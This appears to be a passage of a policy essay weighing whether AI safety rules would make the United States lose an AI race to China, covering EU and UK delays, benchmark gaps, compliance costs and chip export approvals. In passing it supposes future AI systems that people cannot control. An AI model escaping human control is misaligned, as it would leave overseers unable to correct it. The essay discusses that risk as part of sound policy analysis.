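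The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, despite the companies' letter. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Independent experts had finished the code of practice in July 2025, so developers had guidance on how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed even though it had asked for a two-year delay that same month, so it did not regard these duties as impossible to meet.

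The EU delayed its rules for hiring software and medical devices rather than relaxing its rules for general-purpose models. If fear of losing a race to build the best models had driven the retreat, the EU should have relaxed the general-purpose rules first, because the others matter much less to such a race. American pressure would also have been more likely to target the general-purpose rules, since most providers of those models are American. This is good evidence that both causes had limited influence on what Brussels chose to postpone.

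But keeping these duties would also hold Europe back less than a similar rule would hold back America. Mistral was the only European company near the frontier, so a rule that slowed all the leading developers might even help Europe catch up. A European official could therefore believe the AI race mattered and still support keeping the duties.

### China as one of two rivals

In official texts, European politicians usually named China together with the United States, if they named it at all. Kyle wrote in his foreword to the British plan that Britain "risks falling behind the advances in Artificial Intelligence made in the USA and China", which is the plan's only mention of China. When Clifford wrote that Britain was "falling behind" on copyright law, he meant behind the EU, whose rules he considered friendlier to AI developers. Starmer wrote in his foreword to the government's response that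 "this race is speeding up", but he named no competitor. He worried that some countries would export AI breakthroughs and others would have to buy them.

Draghi also called for Europe to close "the innovation gap with the US and China". He wrote at length about China alone, but mostly as a subsidised competitor in clean technology and cars and as a supplier of raw materials. His figures on AI were mainly about America, where companies had developed about 70% of foundation models since 2017.

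The argument in these texts differs from the one Cruz and OpenAI made in Washington. A country that falls behind two rivals loses income, influence and control over technology it depends on, and it loses most of these even if the country in the lead is a friendly democracy. European leaders therefore didn't need to claim that Chinese values would triumph. Abiri's definition of the sacrifice of regulation covers both arguments, because he describes it as an attempt to outrun adversaries, "usually China or the United States". By that definition the European retreat supports his account, but it doesn't show that fear of China contributed to it.

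In November 2026, the Commons committee wrote that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. It warned that Chinese developers in particular were releasing open-weight models that are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. The MPs took this as a reason for stronger safeguards, including for irreversible releases.

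### What Europe shows about America

The European retreat shows that a government can loosen AI rules without believing that it is about to lose to China. Slow growth, complaints from companies, unfinished standards and American pressure explain all or nearly all of what Britain and the EU did. American politicians who cited China might also have deregulated without that argument.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because some of the causes in Europe were absent in America. The American economy was growing faster than Europe's, as Cruz liked to point out, so slow growth may be enough to explain a decision in London but not be relevant to one in Texas or Tennessee. The United States also had no large AI law whose technical standards were late. Lobbying by the same companies and the wish to attract investment are the causes most likely to have mattered in both places.

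The cases are also not independent, because American officials were pressing Europeans to deregulate and may have done so partly to beat China. Most of the recorded pressure concerned fines, taxes and market access, which a protectionist president would have complained about anyway. But nobody outside the negotiations knows everything that American officials said, and British ministers may have known that those officials would see a frontier AI bill as helping China.

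The moratorium that Congress considered would also have gone much further than the British and EU retreats. Britain delayed a bill that would mainly have made voluntary testing compulsory. The EU postponed some duties by 12 to 16 months but kept the ones for frontier models. The causes that were enough to produce a modest delay in the EU might not have been enough to produce a moratorium, and fear of China may account for some of the difference.

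## Would AI safety rules make the United States lose to China?

According to the China argument, safety rules would make the United States lose a race that decides who has power. Abiri tests this argument by asking only whether deregulation would make a country more secure, leaving aside whether "arms race" is a fair description of AI.

Abiri thinks supporters of deregulation rely on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of speed from deregulation opens a gap that rivals can't quickly close. The "low drag" assumption is that rules slow developers down or raise their expenses enough to matter in the race. The "net security benefit" assumption is that reaching the frontier first protects a country more than hasty, lightly governed deployment endangers it. His evidence is strong against some kinds of deregulation and weak against others,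 and none of it matters much unless China is racing.

### Is China racing?

In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, mainly argues that China is not racing to AGI, though he accepts that it competes with the United States. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the leadership has not made it a national target. The government has instead promoted the use of AI across the economy through its AI+ Initiative.

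Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, and that in the five-year plan of March 2026 the state promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The state also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led AGI project would probably require. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent.

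There is also good evidence that Beijing is competing in AI. On 25 April 2025, President Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He told officials to recognise the gaps in China's position, redouble their efforts, and mobilise national resources to master advanced chips and basic software. According to the official account, he stressed practical applications and also asked for laws and a system to warn of AI risks.

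Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline cited by Amadori and colleagues, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build it. These companies have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

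Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. This explanation for their restraint is not very reassuring, because if China is holding back for lack of chips, it may stop once it has them.

The wider literature is also divided over the phrase "AI Cold War". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications from 2024 or earlier, along with major policy documents. Writers who accept the phrase point out that most AI has both civilian and military uses, and that China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Critics say the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology companies resist regulation, and encourages each government to treat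 AI as a military matter because the other does.

The review is a better guide to the arguments than to China's current strength. He and Heeks searched for the words "AI cold war", which probably turned up many authors with strong views on the phrase. Their evidence for exaggeration includes patents and company valuations from years before DeepSeek released R1, and they acknowledge that R1 reopened the question of whether China could catch up.

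China is therefore competing for markets, influence and military advantage, but there is little evidence that its government is rushing towards AGI. In this kind of competition, a company that releases a product six weeks late loses some sales. A short delay could be decisive only if there were a finish line, and critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that AI competition has none.

### How far ahead is America?

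In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The next month the best Chinese model scored 28% below the best American one, but on a different index, so both figures can be correct.

Bloomberg Intelligence compared AI models using LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. When both scores are above 80 out of 100, the better model has little room to show its advantage. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

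The larger gap comes from the company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines many tests into one score. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, including one for how often a model makes things up. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).

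Percentages like these can't be compared with a regulatory delay, which is measured in weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group, measures how much earlier an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. On its index, which also combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Those data end around the start of 2026, but Tom's Hardware cites a later Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine.

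Epoch AI's other widely quoted figure, a four-month gap for 2026, compares models whose weights anyone can download with models that companies keep private. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the figure does not measure the gap between the United States and China.

Seven months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the American lead, as measured by test scores of models that outsiders can examine. It leaves out what laboratories use internally, how many chips each country has, and how well each country's army and businesses use AI. Since Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from general release, the true gap in capability may sometimes be larger than the public one.

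Tom's Hardware attributes China's recent difficulties to tighter American rules on renting chips in Asian data centres and better defences against distillation, neither of which relaxed safety rules. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index was this wide in the first year that California's SB 53 applied. That is only weak evidence that such laws are harmless, because SB 53 is light and many other things changed in 2026. But it does suggest that access to chips affects the lead much more than a disclosure law does.

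### How long a lead lasts

Abiri argues that a lead in AI would not last because AI knowledge spreads. He reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model with the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022. Developers published the weights of nearly two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and 47% of the top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

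This explains why a rival can match a particular American model within months. By then, American companies have usually built a better one, so the United States has so far kept a short lead. According to Epoch, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

Supporters of deregulation can also argue that a seven-month lead could become permanent if the dominance doctrine is right about AI taking over AI research. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers such a "phase change" plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. Abiri's figures can't rule it out because they come from years when people did nearly all the research.

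Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow down by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, but no more (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). By this test, a seven-month lead leaves room for many safety rules.

Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the think tank GovAI, doubts that Washington would ever use that room. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". Someone who accepts Amodei's test but won't say how large a lead is enough can reject any rule, however far behind China is.

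### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission was promoting its own law, so it had a reason to prefer low figures.

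The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later defended federal preemption, estimated the same year that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. It said a small company using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The center belongs to a foundation that technology companies help fund. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, replied that the center had applied the costs of high-risk systems to all AI spending and had assumed that companies weren't already doing any of the required work. CEPS was not neutral either, since it had worked on the Commission's cost study.

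Neither side tried to estimate how long the Act would delay the training of a frontier model. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's estimate of what preemption would save the federal government does not measure this delay either. OpenAI, however, said that the safeguards it adopted after the Hugging Face attack had delayed its research. It did not say by how much, but its statement is evidence that serious precautions can slow a laboratory down.

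Abiri argues that rules cost little, and he thinks good ones often speed companies up. One of his examples is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Another is the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

These examples show that a regulator can work faster, but drug companies still wait ten months, and the examples don't show that companies would have been slower without a regulator. He also presents a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity as early evidence on AI regulation, but those investors were talking about growth in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

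He is more convincing about Europe. Citing the law professor Anu Bradford, he attributes Europe's technology gap with America mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, Cruz's comparison of the two economies is weak evidence of what an AI safety rule would do in California.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier developer spends $10 billion a year, and a law requiring it to publish safety plans and report incidents costs it $5 million a year, or 0.05% of its spending. If delay is proportional to cost, the company loses 0.05% of a year's progress, or a little over four hours, each year. At that rate, the delays would take more than a thousand years to erase a seven-month lead.

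Delay may not be proportional to cost. If the people who write the safety reports are also the few who know how to train the model, their time is worth more to the company than their salaries. But even a delay a hundred times as long as estimated would be about 18 days a year.

If a law made the company hold each finished model for six weeks while a government agency tested it, the delay would take up a fifth of a seven-month lead, and more than a third of a four-month lead, the smallest gap Epoch found. That would be a serious setback, and the price of the test in dollars would not reflect it.

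However, holding every release for six weeks would delay the whole schedule by six weeks in total, not by six more weeks with each model. The lead in released models would fall from about thirty weeks to twenty-four and stay there, as long as the company could train its next model during the hold. The company could also use the held model internally, so a hold would do more damage in a race for customers than in a race to automate AI research. If a rule stopped training, the company would lose another week of work for every week the rule applied.

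### Do the rules bind Chinese companies?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make no exception for Chinese developers that meet their thresholds and do business in those states. Alibaba's revenue is far above the $500 million that triggers SB 53's main duties, so the law could cover Alibaba if it trained a large enough model and offered it in California.

Smaller Chinese companies might fall below the thresholds, but so would American start-ups of the same size. Laws on the use of AI create even less of a difference between American and Chinese companies. An employer in Denver that must check its hiring software for discrimination must do so whether the software runs on an American or a Chinese model.

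OpenAI's complaint that states can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against foreign ones is still fair. A state could reduce the difference, but not eliminate it, by placing duties on the American companies that host or sell foreign models.

Chinese developers also have rules at home. Under the 2023 rules, every company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has to use lawfully obtained training data and respect the state's limits on content. Services that could influence public opinion also need security assessments and filings. Under a February 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and privacy violations, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers have to be acceptable.

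China's registration rules are closer than anything in American law to the "prior approval" that Altman called disastrous. Still, 346 services had completed registration by March 2025, according to a report that Abiri cites, and Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with American ones while the rules applied. Regulation on this scale is evidently compatible with rapid progress.

But the rules exempt products that companies don't offer to the public, so a laboratory can train and study a model without going through the process. Regulators also softened their first draft, which had required AI output to be true and accurate. Abiri quotes the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the same rules "quite heavy-handed". Both descriptions can be right if the rules are strict on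 paper but officials apply them flexibly. American companies can't count on all fifty state attorneys general to be as flexible.

### Uncertainty, small firms and fifty laws

On uncertainty, Abiri argues that companies can plan around rules that are shared, clear and settled in advance. Defenders of preemption can reasonably reply that fifty state legislatures, each able to amend its laws every year, are unlikely to provide such rules. His evidence therefore supports a single federal standard, which most of the companies said they wanted, but not the 2025 moratorium, which offered them no federal rules to plan around.

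They are also right that compliance hurts small firms most, as Abiri concedes. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. A safety law can avoid much of this burden by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for its main duties, though a company that grows past the threshold then faces all of those duties at once.

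If every state passed its own law that cost $5 million to comply with, and no company could reuse any of the work, the developer in the worked example that spends $10 billion a year would pay $250 million. That is 2.5% of its annual budget, or about nine days of spending. A start-up that spends $50 million a year would owe five times its budget. The assumption is extreme, because states copy from one another and a company can send much the same report to several of them. The patchwork of state laws could therefore destroy a small company while barely slowing the leading laboratories, and the China argument is about the speed of those laboratories.

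Besides costing developers money, a patchwork of state laws could impose contradictory requirements. If one state required a model to refuse certain requests and another forbade it to refuse them, a developer would have to build separate versions or leave a market. Such conflicts would justify federal preemption regardless of competition with China.

### Would a faster America be safer?

The best security argument against American rules is that they don't bind everyone who can cause harm. If rules slowed American labs enough for a Chinese model to take the lead, the world's most capable model might have weaker safeguards. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models make this a reasonable worry.

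Abiri answers that racing creates its own dangers. He expects cyberattacks and automated disinformation in the near term, AI help with biological weapons later, and eventually systems that people can't control. Because AI capabilities spread so quickly, he thinks a country that races ahead without safeguards soon faces rivals with the same capabilities. Within months of Mythos Preview, an open Chinese model appeared that could build attack tools about as well. Loss of control, which Rendall and colleagues also fear, would be a danger even if no rival copied the technology.

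This is a strong reply to the claim that speed always brings security, but it doesn't show that any particular rule helps. For example, requiring a company to publish its safety plans doesn't by itself stop anyone from distilling its model. Supporters of a rule have to show which risk it reduces and by how much, just as opponents have to show how long a delay it causes.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

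The China argument is very weak against disclosure and incident reporting rules. These rules probably delay AI companies by hours or days a year, and they can apply to Chinese companies that do business in the state that passes them. The argument is even weaker against laws on deepfakes, voice cloning or hiring software. Requirements to protect model weights from theft help preserve the American lead, so anyone worried about losing to China has a reason to support them.

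A mandatory test before release is a harder case because it could use up a fifth of the lead or more, and an understaffed agency might take much longer than six weeks. Congress could limit the damage by setting a deadline and letting developers continue other work during the test. Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the test is to catch something dangerous and how much one thinks could happen in those weeks.

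The argument is strongest against rules that only America follows and that stop development itself, such as a cap on training computation, a long pause, or a licence that an agency can delay indefinitely. An eight-month pause would be longer than America's average lead over China. China has also opposed international frameworks that might contain its progress, according to Abiri, so America could not assume that China would stop too. Anyone who supports such a rule without an agreement with China has to accept that America might fall behind, and argue that losing control of AI would be worse.

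## Did the people who used the argument act as if they believed it?

The China argument is weak against light safety rules, but the people who used it in 2025 may still have believed it. One way to check is to look at what they did when beating China meant giving up money or support. Usually they didn't have to give up either. A company that sells software to the Pentagon will ask for a bigger defence budget whether it fears China or just wants the contract, so its request is little evidence of what it believes. Chip sales are a better test, because an American company profits from them while Chinese developers gain computing power.

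### "When the Chips are Down"

The 2026 paper "When the Chips are Down", by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines how technology companies used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four presented much of the material in a Transformer article that compares what companies said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with what they were selling or asking for. The article also quotes specialists on Chinese policy.

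In this account, companies mostly promoted the idea of an AI race with China alongside measures that would make them money. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion in these years, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

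The article acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers and officials who feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. It places Anthropic closer to this group than to the companies that wanted to sell more chips. It also discloses a conflict of interest, because Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded some of the research institutes that shaped those controls and has close links with Anthropic.

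A study like this can show that companies talked about China when they had something to gain, but not what an official would have done if nobody had mentioned China. A researcher would need evidence of how the decision was made, such as early drafts, meeting notes, or a legislator who changed sides after a briefing. Examples of companies invoking the race with China also don't show how often the same companies lobbied without mentioning it. Google, for instance, made its case for federal preemption in March 2025 without citing China.

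Some of the examples fit sincere belief just as well as self-interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after he published "Situational Awareness". The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. He has made money from the race, but anyone who really expected AGI by 2027 would have wanted to own the same investments.

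AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* was more systematic. It examined 100 articles published around four events, the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, for patterns of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. It found 249 cases. The most common kinds included claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, which a company can make without mentioning China. However, none of the four events took place in Washington, where companies had the most reason to talk about China.

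Companies may also not have been the main source of the framing of AI as a race. He and Heeks attribute it largely to governments and commentators who treat AI as a security matter. If so, companies attached their requests to a fear that officials already had. They gained by doing so, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, because the race with China brings American AI firms patronage from their own government, and perhaps from other governments that want a place in the race.

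### Approving chips for China

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That same month, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for the sales and had a close relationship with Trump, according to Lau and colleagues.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. That is more than 400 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The New York Times reported that other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

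None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals may have done little for Chinese developers. The approvals still show what the administration was willing to allow. Rendall and colleagues see the decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

The approvals look especially odd given the administration's campaign against state laws. A shortage of advanced chips slows Chinese laboratories far more than a disclosure law like SB 53 slows American ones, so an official whose priority was keeping the lead should have worried more about the chips than about the state laws.

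### The case for selling

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until 2026, responded that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's" (quoted in Transformer). On this view, China will get its computing power with or without American chips. If Washington blocks the sales, Chinese developers have to buy from companies like Huawei, which can spend the revenue on making better chips. Allowing the sales keeps those developers writing software for Nvidia's chips and preserves America's influence over them as a supplier.

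There is some support for this. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* says that poorly communicated export controls have led other countries to push out American technology companies, even where local alternatives aren't ready. That is a reason to sell more freely to India or Brazil, but it doesn't show that selling to China is wise.

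Supporters of the controls can quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been his company's problem: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, cited him in a debate reported by IT Brief UK. American chips also give Washington influence over China only if China keeps depending on them. Xi Jinping wants China to master advanced chips itself, so Beijing seems likely to use American chips only until it can replace them with its own.

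Whether the sales make sense depends largely on how soon AGI arrives. If it is a few years away and the first country to build it wins permanently, selling a rival hundreds of thousands of chips would be reckless. Several of Trump's advisers do not think AGI is that close. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For someone with his view, the race is a long contest for customers, and selling chips is a way to compete.

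But that view also weakens the China argument against safety rules, because in a race that long, American companies can make up for the small delays the rules cause. It is hard to defend both the chip sales and the claim that small delays are dangerous. Sacks could reply that state laws on the use of AI slow its adoption, which matters a great deal in a contest for customers. That would be a reason to oppose Colorado's law on hiring software, but not SB 53, which does not regulate customers.

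The administration's record may also be inconsistent because different people made different decisions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* warns against reading the AI Action Plan as a clear strategy, because rival factions were still fighting over each decision. An official who wrote about dominance in July may have opposed the H200 sales in December. The sales are therefore better evidence that beating China was not the government's overriding aim than that any one official was lying.

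In November 2026, after reports of failures in policing chip sales, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress was considering going further with proposals such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. They were willing to reduce a large American company's sales to hold China back, although neither would lose money himself.

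### Which companies supported chip controls

Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also resisted stronger controls. Anthropic wanted export controls tightened.

Meta's position is the hardest to reconcile with putting competition with China first. It funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Yet Meta belongs to a trade group that resisted tighter limits on chips, and it told the White House that restricting open models would hand the lead to companies like DeepSeek. A trade group does not speak for every member on every subject, and Meta's argument for open models may be right. But on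 state laws, chips and open models, the policy that Meta or its trade group presented as good for America was also the cheaper one for Meta.

Anthropic's support for chip controls is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the company sells no chips and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) takes the company's warnings about AI seriously but says they should not be used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

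Anthropic's own sales are a better test of whether it believed the argument. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, which by its own later estimate cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Cutting off these customers may also have made it harder for rivals to copy its models, but the lost revenue was still a real cost, and the decision fits what Dario Amodei had been writing about China since 2024.

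Anthropic also asked the White House for mandatory testing, opposed the moratorium and supported SB 53. If its behaviour shows that it believed America was in a race with China, at least one firm took the threat from China seriously without concluding that safety rules would make America lose. Nvidia, which resisted the export controls most openly, had the most to gain from selling to China.

### OpenAI's "AGI Manhattan Project" claim

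In 2017, Sam Altman claimed to American intelligence officials that Beijing had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", which is the oldest reported case of an AI company citing China to ask for money. He made the claim repeatedly, the New Yorker reported in 2026. When officials pressed him for a source, he answered, "I've heard things," according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

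Altman may have believed a rumour, at a time when many Americans were exaggerating China's AI plans. One official concluded that he was making a sales pitch, but that is a judgement about his motives, and it is known publicly through one magazine. Still, someone who sincerely feared a secret Chinese programme would have wanted the intelligence agencies to find it, and would have told them as precisely as he could where to look.

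The New Yorker also described a proposal from that year, known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". According to Landymore, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, talked about playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, compared it to a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. The company dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit.

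OpenAI dismissed this account as ridiculous and said the discussions were about encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. The denial did not cover what Altman had told officials about China. If the New Yorker is right about the countries plan, at least one of OpenAI's leaders was willing in 2017 to consider offering the technology to Beijing. Eight years later, Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, which warned that New York's RAISE Act would help China win. He could have changed his mind about China in that time, as many Americans did.

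OpenAI used the China argument to ask for funding in 2017, when it had almost no safety regulation to oppose. The episode is therefore better evidence of how readily the company's leaders invoked a race with China than of their later views on regulation.

### Officials who seem to have believed it

The best evidence of sincere belief comes from people who talked about China in private and then acted on what they said. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published shortly before Biden left office, describes two reporters' conversations with his senior officials, who spoke anonymously. The officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but were "unusually blunt" about keeping China from winning the AI race. The article paraphrases them as saying that "nothing else matters."

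That last line is the reporters' paraphrase, and officials who talk to reporters usually hope to influence the coverage. But the Biden administration had also restricted chip sales at a cost to American companies, which makes the account more believable. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted America to stay several generations ahead in chips and AI, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). He called his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a few critical technologies.

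Sullivan saw beating China and regulating AI as parts of the same task, and did not conclude that America should drop its safety rules. He told Axios that the government might need a new relationship with AI companies, possibly including "guardrails and regulation", and that Trump should try to agree on a global framework for AI with Xi. After leaving office, he told PBS that the high stakes put a premium on computing power, talent and electricity, but also "a very high premium on safety".

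Republicans in the Trump administration had a similar fear but drew a different conclusion. In Paris, Vance had not claimed that safety rules would let China win. He later said that if America paused AI development for safety's sake, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The China argument is strongest against a pause like the one he described. His worry may well be sincere, but it doesn't justify opposing a law that only requires reports.

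Leading Democrats also described AI as a race with China. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere". In January 2025 he told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*), and he used the comparison to ask for more bipartisan work on AI. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the fear of a world dominated by communist China as a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared.

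Agreement between the parties is weaker evidence of belief than private conversations, because both parties had political reasons to sound tough on China. But it does count against the idea that industry simply invented the race framing. Schumer and Sullivan had little to gain from Nvidia's or OpenAI's profits, and neither cited the race to call for a ban on state laws.

### Lobbying and advertising

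Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, analysed five years of lobbying disclosures and found that lobbying activity on AI had grown by 265% in three years (*Generative Influence*, 2026). In 2025 the software and services industry had 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for 200 corporate clients. They made up 30% of all AI lobbyists, which implies a total of about 4,800. Many of the others worked for hospitals, banks, manufacturers and other users of AI, whose main concern was probably not China. Eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Hillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing* (2026).

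These disclosures list the subjects lobbyists discussed, not the arguments they made, so they don't show how much money went into warnings about China. The American Edge Project did warn about China in its 2025 Facebook and television advertisements, which said that America was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge". Other advertisements supported the moratorium on state laws with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Homeland Security News Wire.

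Leading the Future raised more than $100 million, a large sum in politics but a small expense for companies putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. The cryptocurrency industry's main fund had raised more, $193 million, for the same elections by the time Hillier wrote.

The results were poor for the money, since the moratorium and the later attempt at preemption both failed in Congress, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. Altman himself criticised the industry's political spending as ineffective in an October 2026 Politico interview, which InoSMI published in Russian as *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). The advertisements about China may still have had some effect, either by making Hochul more willing to weaken the RAISE Act or by winning votes that other issues then outweighed. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

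The spending is also weak evidence about sincerity, because a company that feared a Chinese victory would pay to defeat rules it thought would cause one. A company would give stronger evidence by spending on measures that hurt China without helping itself, such as more staff for the agency that catches chip smugglers.

### What voters think about speed and safety

Politicians who warn about China may be telling voters what they want to hear. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, similarly suggests that companies and officials use hostility to China to sell AI, because AI is unpopular and hostility to China still wins attention. The article cites several polls from 2026. In a Pew Research Center poll, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found that 71% opposed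 building AI data centres in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, three in four thought AI companies were not doing enough to keep their products from seriously harming society.

These results make it hard to argue that voters were demanding faster AI. But none of the questions reported in the article mentioned China or offered a choice between speed and safety. Someone who thinks companies should do more to prevent harm might still oppose a safety rule after hearing that it would let China take the lead.

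To measure how much a warning about China changes people's answers, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample whether AI companies should have to test their models even if that slows them down, and ask the other half the same question with a sentence about China added. The wording would matter a great deal, because "let China win" and "release new models a few weeks later" can describe the same rule, and a company or campaign group paying for the poll could choose whichever suited it.

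Polls so far suggest that politicians who opposed AI safety rules in 2026 were taking some risk with voters. A sincere fear of China would explain why they took it, but so would a dislike of regulation or a need for donations.
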